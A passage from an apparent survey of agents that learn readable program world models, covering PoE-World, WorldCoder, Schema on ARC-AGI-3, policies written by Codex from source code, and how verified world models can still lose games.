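PoE-World was the only method to reach the key, but it lost clearly at Pong. Its planner was unreliable, succeeding in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge and four of nine with the new layout. Without the constraints, it succeeded twice on each layout, but nine attempts are too few to be sure that the constraints made the difference.

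WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines of code. It let the player fly around the map and included an ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and correctly represented how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement. WorldCoder must either keep or rewrite a faulty rule, while PoE-World can reduce the rule's weight.

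### Other ways to handle chance and size

*One Life to Learn* (2025) also builds its model from separate laws with learned weights. PoE-World begins with a demonstration by people who know what matters in the game, whereas here the agent has a single episode and no guidance about what to try. A language model proposes laws from the record of that episode, and the system adjusts their weights to fit what happened. A separate component extracts the quantities the laws must predict, so the learning procedure doesn't depend on how the environment stores its state. The agent can't restart to repeat an experiment, so a law about something that happened once has very little evidence behind it.

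In CASSANDRA, which appeared in January 2026, a language model writes code for the variables that follow fixed rules and helps build a probabilistic graph for the ones that involve chance. In a model of a coffee shop, for instance, code could subtract each sale from the stock, while the graph could link the number of customers to the weather. PoE-World instead gets its probabilities from the weights of many programs.

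TheoryCoder-2, from February 2026, reduces planning by working at two levels. The upper level plans a sequence of abstract actions such as "get the key" and "open the door", each with its conditions and effects. The lower level uses a Python transition model to find the moves that carry out each action. Suppose a task has three stages of ten moves each, with four possible moves at every step. There are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible sequences of 30 moves. Planning each stage separately leaves 3 × 4¹⁰, or about three million. The upper plan is also short enough to read. People had to supply the abstract actions for the first TheoryCoder, but TheoryCoder-2 learns them with the help of a language model.

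### Turning a rule book into a program

Board and card games come with written rules, so an agent doesn't have to discover them. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model translate a game's rules and some example games into Python. A tree search then used the program to choose moves. AlphaZero also plans using a game's rules, but programmers wrote them into its code.

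*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that such a program needs, which return the legal moves, the result of a move, whose turn it is, what each player can see, and the final scores. Unlike MuZero, a planner that uses these functions considers only moves the program lists as legal. But if a rule in the program is wrong, the planner will make illegal moves or miss legal ones.

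Card games need one more function, because players can't see the whole state. This function makes up a complete history of the game that fits everything the player has seen, and the planner searches from many such histories. Suppose a game has only a king, a queen and a jack. If a player holds the king and has seen nothing else, the function should give the opponent the queen half the time and the jack the other half. If it never dealt the jack, the planner would play badly even if every rule about moves were correct. Someone comparing the program with the rule book could easily miss this error, because rule books don't explain how to guess an opponent's cards.

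Lehrach and colleagues compared their agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in ten games, half of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games so that Gemini could not have seen them before. The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but also found that a program can predict random games accurately and still be inadequate for play.

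### What a person can read in these programs

According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the main attraction of this approach is that people can inspect, replay and independently check the transition model's code, because the language model writes it but doesn't run it. The planner runs the same code when it chooses an action, so a rule in the code can faithfully explain a choice. If the delivery robot avoids a corridor because its function treats every door as closed, an engineer can find that line and correct it.

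Readers can also follow WorldCoder's corrections to see what the agent learned and which observation made it change its program. In AlfWorld, later corrections included the rules that the agent can't take an object out of a closed container or cool food while the fridge is closed. The language model also names its own functions, whereas Pasula and colleagues had to name "onclear" themselves.

But function names can be misleading. WorldCoder's solution to the key-and-box task includes a function called "check_no_obstacle_between". According to its comment, it makes sure that no wall or door stands between the agent and an object. The number of squares it checks is the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances between the two. One of these distances is always zero because the agent faces along a row or column, so the function checks no squares and always returns "true". This did no harm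 because the agent picks up objects only from the next square.

Optimism also makes it harder for readers to know which rules the agent has tested. In the same task, the program contained rules for picking up, dropping and unlocking things before the agent had done any of them. Some of these guesses were right and others were wrong, but they looked exactly like tested rules, so a reader would need the agent's records as well as its code to tell them apart.

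Length is a more obvious limit on interpretability. A programmer could read WorldCoder's 250 lines on AlfWorld in one sitting, but PoE-World's 4,000 lines would take much longer, and the reader would also have to work out how the weighted programs combine. PoE-World's small programs do make it easier to look up a single subject, such as ladders. Each program can use the whole history of the game instead of shared hidden variables, so changing one program doesn't force changes to the others.

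People still supply most of the terms these programs use to describe the world. Tang and colleagues gave WorldCoder named objects and fields. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a program to find the objects in each Atari image, but it was so unreliable that they had to adapt it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. *OPINE-World* (2026) tries to do more of this automatically. Its agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do. It works out the objects, their types and their relations from what it observes, and tracks how uncertain it is about the objects. It also keeps a plain-language description alongside the Python code, which could help people who don't program, as long as the description matches the code.

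Tang and colleagues call WorldCoder's Sokoban program human-understandable, and argue that code lets people audit what the system knows because programming languages are designed for people to read. Dainese and colleagues also describe code as interpretable. Neither paper reports testing this with human readers, and neither do the papers on EMPA and PoE-World. The 300 participants in the EMPA study played the games but did not read EMPA's rules. It is therefore unknown how often a programmer would notice a wrong rule in one of these models, or whether reading the code would help anyone predict the agent's next action.

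## How well agents plan with readable programs, 2026

A person can check a readable program line by line, but the program helps an agent only if it leads to good actions. In 2026, several groups measured how well agents did with such programs. Some agents had the environment's source code, which contains the exact rules, while others had to work out the rules by playing.

### Writing a policy from the source code

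A simulated environment is a program, and its source code contains both the transition model and the rewards. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the language model GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the code, wrote a policy (a program that chooses actions), and tested and revised it using at most 1,600 episodes. The finished policy ran without the language model and received the same observations as the agents it competed with. WorldCoder's planner runs its transition model every time it acts, whereas Codex used the transition model only to write the policy.

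The 16 tasks included StarCraft II battles, coordination between simulated particles, small grid worlds, and landing or walking under simulated physics. The programs beat a standard model-free method on 15 of them. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, which the programs won 85% of the time and the model-free method won 95% of the time. Methods that learn a neural transition model beat the programs on four tasks, two of which involved a two-legged walker.

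The programs usually needed far less experience. The table shows how many steps each method took to reach a target score. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the target was 80% success.

| Task | Codex with source code | Model-free method | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1,789 | never reached | 400,000 |
| Moon lander, no wind | 20,316 | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 |
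| Two-legged walker | 529,773 | 633,333 | 2,166,667 |

In another set of tests, Codex had the source code and a fixed set of recorded experience, but could not try out its programs. These are average scores, and higher is better:

| Tasks | Codex with source code | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
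| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping (MuJoCo) | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

Among the other methods, CQL, which learns cautious action values from recorded data, did best on the running and hopping tasks. The source code for these tasks specifies exactly how the joints respond to each force, but deriving a good gait from it by reasoning alone is hard.

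### What the source code added

Comparing step counts is unfair because only Codex received the exact rules. DreamerV3 used part of its 400,000 steps to learn what a key does, which Codex could read in the rules. A planner that ran the source code as a simulator would be a fairer comparison, since it would also need few real steps, but the baselines did not include one. The step counts also leave out the computation used to run the language model, and GPT-6 Astra's training data may already have covered these popular benchmarks.

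Zhang and colleagues also had Codex write policies without the source code, using only task descriptions and public documentation of the interface. Access to the source code improved the average score on eight of the 16 tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. The policies written without it still beat the model-free methods on the same 15 tasks. Most of the advantage over those methods therefore came from the language model's general knowledge and its ability to write and correct programs.

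The source code helped most with the kitchen recordings. The recorded rewards showed when the robot had completed a job, but not which one. The code gave the position at which each object counts as done, so Codex could work out which movements belonged to which object. With the set that had few complete successes, the robot finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes, up from 3%.

Many of the resulting policies are easy to follow. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range unit retreats when a close-range enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the long-range unit has just fired. The close-range units all rank their targets by the same formula, so they tend to attack the same enemy. A reader can predict what each unit will do, but the policy doesn't explain why the distance is 2.8 and not 3.5. To find out, the reader would have to simulate both distances with the transition model. For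 one running task, Codex used a statistical method instead of rules. It computes each action from similarity to recorded cases, which is much harder to follow.

The programs were also sensitive to changes in what the agent could see. When the researchers narrowed its view in four grid worlds from 7 × 7 squares to 5 × 5, success fell from 100% to at most 1%, because the programs were written for input of a different size. Codex revised each program once, without testing it, and success returned to at least 98%. The same kind of revision didn't help in the battle of eight marines against nine. With a shorter range of sight, the original program won 4% of the time and the revised one won 1.7%.

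### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents on games whose rules they have to discover. Each game is a series of puzzles on a 64 × 64 grid of colours. The agent knows which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. Its score for a completed level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1.15, and later levels count for more. The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. If they needed 50 actions and the agent took 100, the level scores 0.25. The total for a game can't exceed 100%.

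Scores have risen quickly. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists official results up to September 2026 on games that ARC Prize does not publish. Models released from February to April scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A harness is the software that connects a language model to the game, and Astra scored 99.9% with a different one that ARC Prize had adapted to the model's provider.

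Schema is a harness in which the language model writes its understanding of the game as a program. The model decides when to use each of four operations:

1. It writes or revises a program that predicts the next screen from the present screen, the action and anything it needs to remember.
2. The harness runs the program on every recorded step and lists the wrong predictions.
3. A search procedure runs the program to find actions that lead to a chosen goal. The goal can be to finish the level or to set up an experiment.
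4. The harness carries out the actions one at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

In one game, the program predicted 138 of 139 recorded steps correctly. It had no rule for the remaining step, in which a key turned from orange to blue. After the language model added one, the program predicted all 139 steps correctly, and the search found a 15-step solution.

WorldCoder received a list of named objects, but Schema's language model must identify which coloured squares form an object and which of its properties matter. This removes much of the work that people did for earlier methods. Schema's formal setting is deterministic, like WorldCoder's.

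Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with ordinary coding tools, in which the same language models could keep notes and run code:

| Language model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With Fable 5, Schema finished all 183 levels in 57% of the actions that people needed. These results come from the 25 public games, which ARC Prize considers easier than the unpublished ones, so they can't be compared directly with the official scores.

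The researchers also removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No test on recorded steps | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

Removing the check during a plan hurt performance the most. In one level, the agent wrongly assumed that it could refuel repeatedly at single-use stations. Without the check, it took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. Searching for plans helped even when the program was accurate. The agent without search started another level with a program that had passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65.

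There is also some evidence that agents can reuse learned rules in new places. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, an agent using Schema learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a 38-action route, in which every step went as predicted. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while the version that kept prose notes had 6,133. A shorter text is not necessarily easier to understand, and the researchers didn't test either with readers.

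### Does the model have to be a program?

The agents in these comparisons had several tools at once. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, tried to separate the tools' effects with four versions of one Codex agent. The first had to describe the game in text. The second also had to maintain a program that models the game. The third was regularly prompted to simplify its program. The fourth added a fixed layout for the program and tools that test it on all recorded steps. All four could run code at any time.

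Each version played the 25 public games once per setting, with these average scores:

| Language model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and tested program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

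Requiring a program did not help by itself, and the text version scored higher in three of the four settings. The version with tests always scored highest, sometimes by a small margin, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the text version. A better language model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than the choice of version.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version finished every level and scored 96.0%, and the tested version scored 98.8%. The text version used 41% fewer actions than people did. An agent with a strong language model therefore doesn't need to maintain a program to do well on these games.

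Small differences in these averages may be due to chance. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the tested version scored 4.8% on one game, but 48% to 100% on the same game in the other settings. A perfect score there would have raised its average by almost four points, which is more than its lead over the text version. Rodionov also warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, so their training data may have included the games.

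These results are compatible with the larger benefit that Zeng and colleagues found. Schema's agents scored 14 points higher with a program than with prose, but they also had tools to test the program and plan with it, and removing any one of those tools eliminated most of that advantage. Writing the rules as code seems to help mainly when the agent uses the code to catch mistakes and search for plans.

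People may find the text version's description easier to read than code, but they can't run it to check whether it predicts the agent's experience. A program doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the agent's moves either. Rodionov's agents had instructions to plan with their programs, but nothing forced them to, and the language model in Schema can also choose actions directly. Before using a rule in the program to explain a move, a reader has to check the logs to see whether a search of the program produced that move.

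### Passing every test and losing the game

Schema tests a program on the agent's own experience. For games with known rules, developers often test the program on random games before a planner uses it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Javier Aguilar Martín) measures how much a planner can lose by relying on a program that passes such a test perfectly.

The main experiment used a small chess-like game that Lehrach and colleagues had invented, played on a 5 × 5 board. A player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Such games would otherwise be draws. The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because most ended sooner. Competent players reached the 100-move limit far more often, in 43% of games by one measurement and 28% by another.

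Suppose a program lacks this rule. A random game reveals the gap with probability r, the rule's rarity, and misses it with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, N of them all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. The program passes the test in that case, and its planner then pays the cost of playing without the rule. The expected harm is therefore

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

To measure the play cost, Aguilar Martín had two planners with the correct rules play each other. One scored 0.495 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half a win. A planner without the rule scored 0.404 against an opponent that had it. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the difference, 0.091, is the play cost. The incomplete model was right about more than 98% of the states the planner visited, but it is an extreme case of objective mismatch because its few errors occurred where they decided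 games.

The table applies the formula to this rule and to one that decides only one random game in 1,000, assuming the same play cost:

| Random test games | Harm, 2.5% rule | Harm, 0.1% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 0.0006 | 0.074 |
| 2,000 | almost 0 | 0.012 |

Two hundred test games are more than enough for the 2.5% rule, but they remove less than a fifth of the harm from the rarer rule. The part of the formula that involves N is exact, but the loss in play has to be measured. The formula assumes that a language model will correctly code any rule that appears in the test games, so the real harm can be greater.

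The planner in the main comparison used hand-written rules, which isolated the effect of the missing rule. Aguilar Martín then had a small version of GPT-5.4 write 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, all on samples that contained no game decided by the missing rule. Planners using these nine programs won 34.5% of their games, compared with 49.9% for planners with the correct rules. This loss is larger than in the main comparison, and may reflect other faults in the programs. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and planners using them won 47.1% of their games.

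The problem doesn't affect every game. In several small games with complete written rules, programs that passed the random test were also right about almost every state the planner reached. In Connect Four, Aguilar Martín could not find a rule that was both rare in random play and important to a good player. The experiments do not show how common such rules are in larger games or outside games.

Errors also matter less if the agent doesn't plan with the program. *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) used rough generated programs only to prepare a value network for training, and the agents then learned faster from real experience.

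### Repairing the program

Aguilar Martín tried to teach the language model the missing rule through examples, using 54 steps from real games and 12 rounds of correction. Both a small and a large GPT-5.4 model reached an accuracy of 0.959, but neither learned the rule. With 120 artificial positions, the small model's accuracy was lower, at 0.916, and the large model's fell to 0.004, apparently because it was fitting positions that could never occur in play. When the written rules included the missing one, the small model coded it correctly on the first attempt, and its program won 53% of its games.

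Each repair had only one run and at most 40 games, so the win rates are rough, but none of the repairs taught the models the rule. Schema's agents, which used newer models and could choose experiments to test their guesses, did work out hidden rules from their own observations, so this failure is not a general limit on language models. But no learner can recover a rule from data the rule did not affect, because programs with and without the rule make the same predictions on that data.

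Aguilar Martín therefore recommends completing the written rules and testing a program either on the situations that a planner reaches or by having it play. In a tiny game with hidden information, built to show how much the choice of test games can matter, a program with a faulty method for guessing the hidden facts passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four mistakes.

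This remedy requires a planner that has the correct rules, or at least access to the real game. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such planner. Schema's check during each plan partly substitutes for one by testing the program in the situations that the agent's plans lead to. But it can reveal a missing rule only after the agent has run into it, and by then the agent may have lost.

### Explanations that depend on the missing rule

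Suppose an agent with the incomplete chess program is one piece ahead at move 98 and lets its opponent capture a piece. The program predicts a draw either way, so if someone asks why the agent didn't protect the piece, the explanation is that protecting it would have made no difference. This explanation is faithful because it gives the agent's actual reason, but it is false about the game, which the agent would have won if it had kept the piece.

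The program declares a draw after 100 moves, so a reader who doesn't know the extra rule would see nothing wrong in the code. The perfect test score would give them more reason to trust the explanation.

If the agent uses the rule but the explanation comes from the incomplete program, the explanation is also unfaithful. The agent protects its piece to win, but protecting it has no benefit in the program.

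High average accuracy again offers little reassurance, because people are most likely to ask about the moves that decided a game, which are the ones where this rule matters. A developer could check such an explanation by playing out both alternatives in the real game, if it can restart from the same position.
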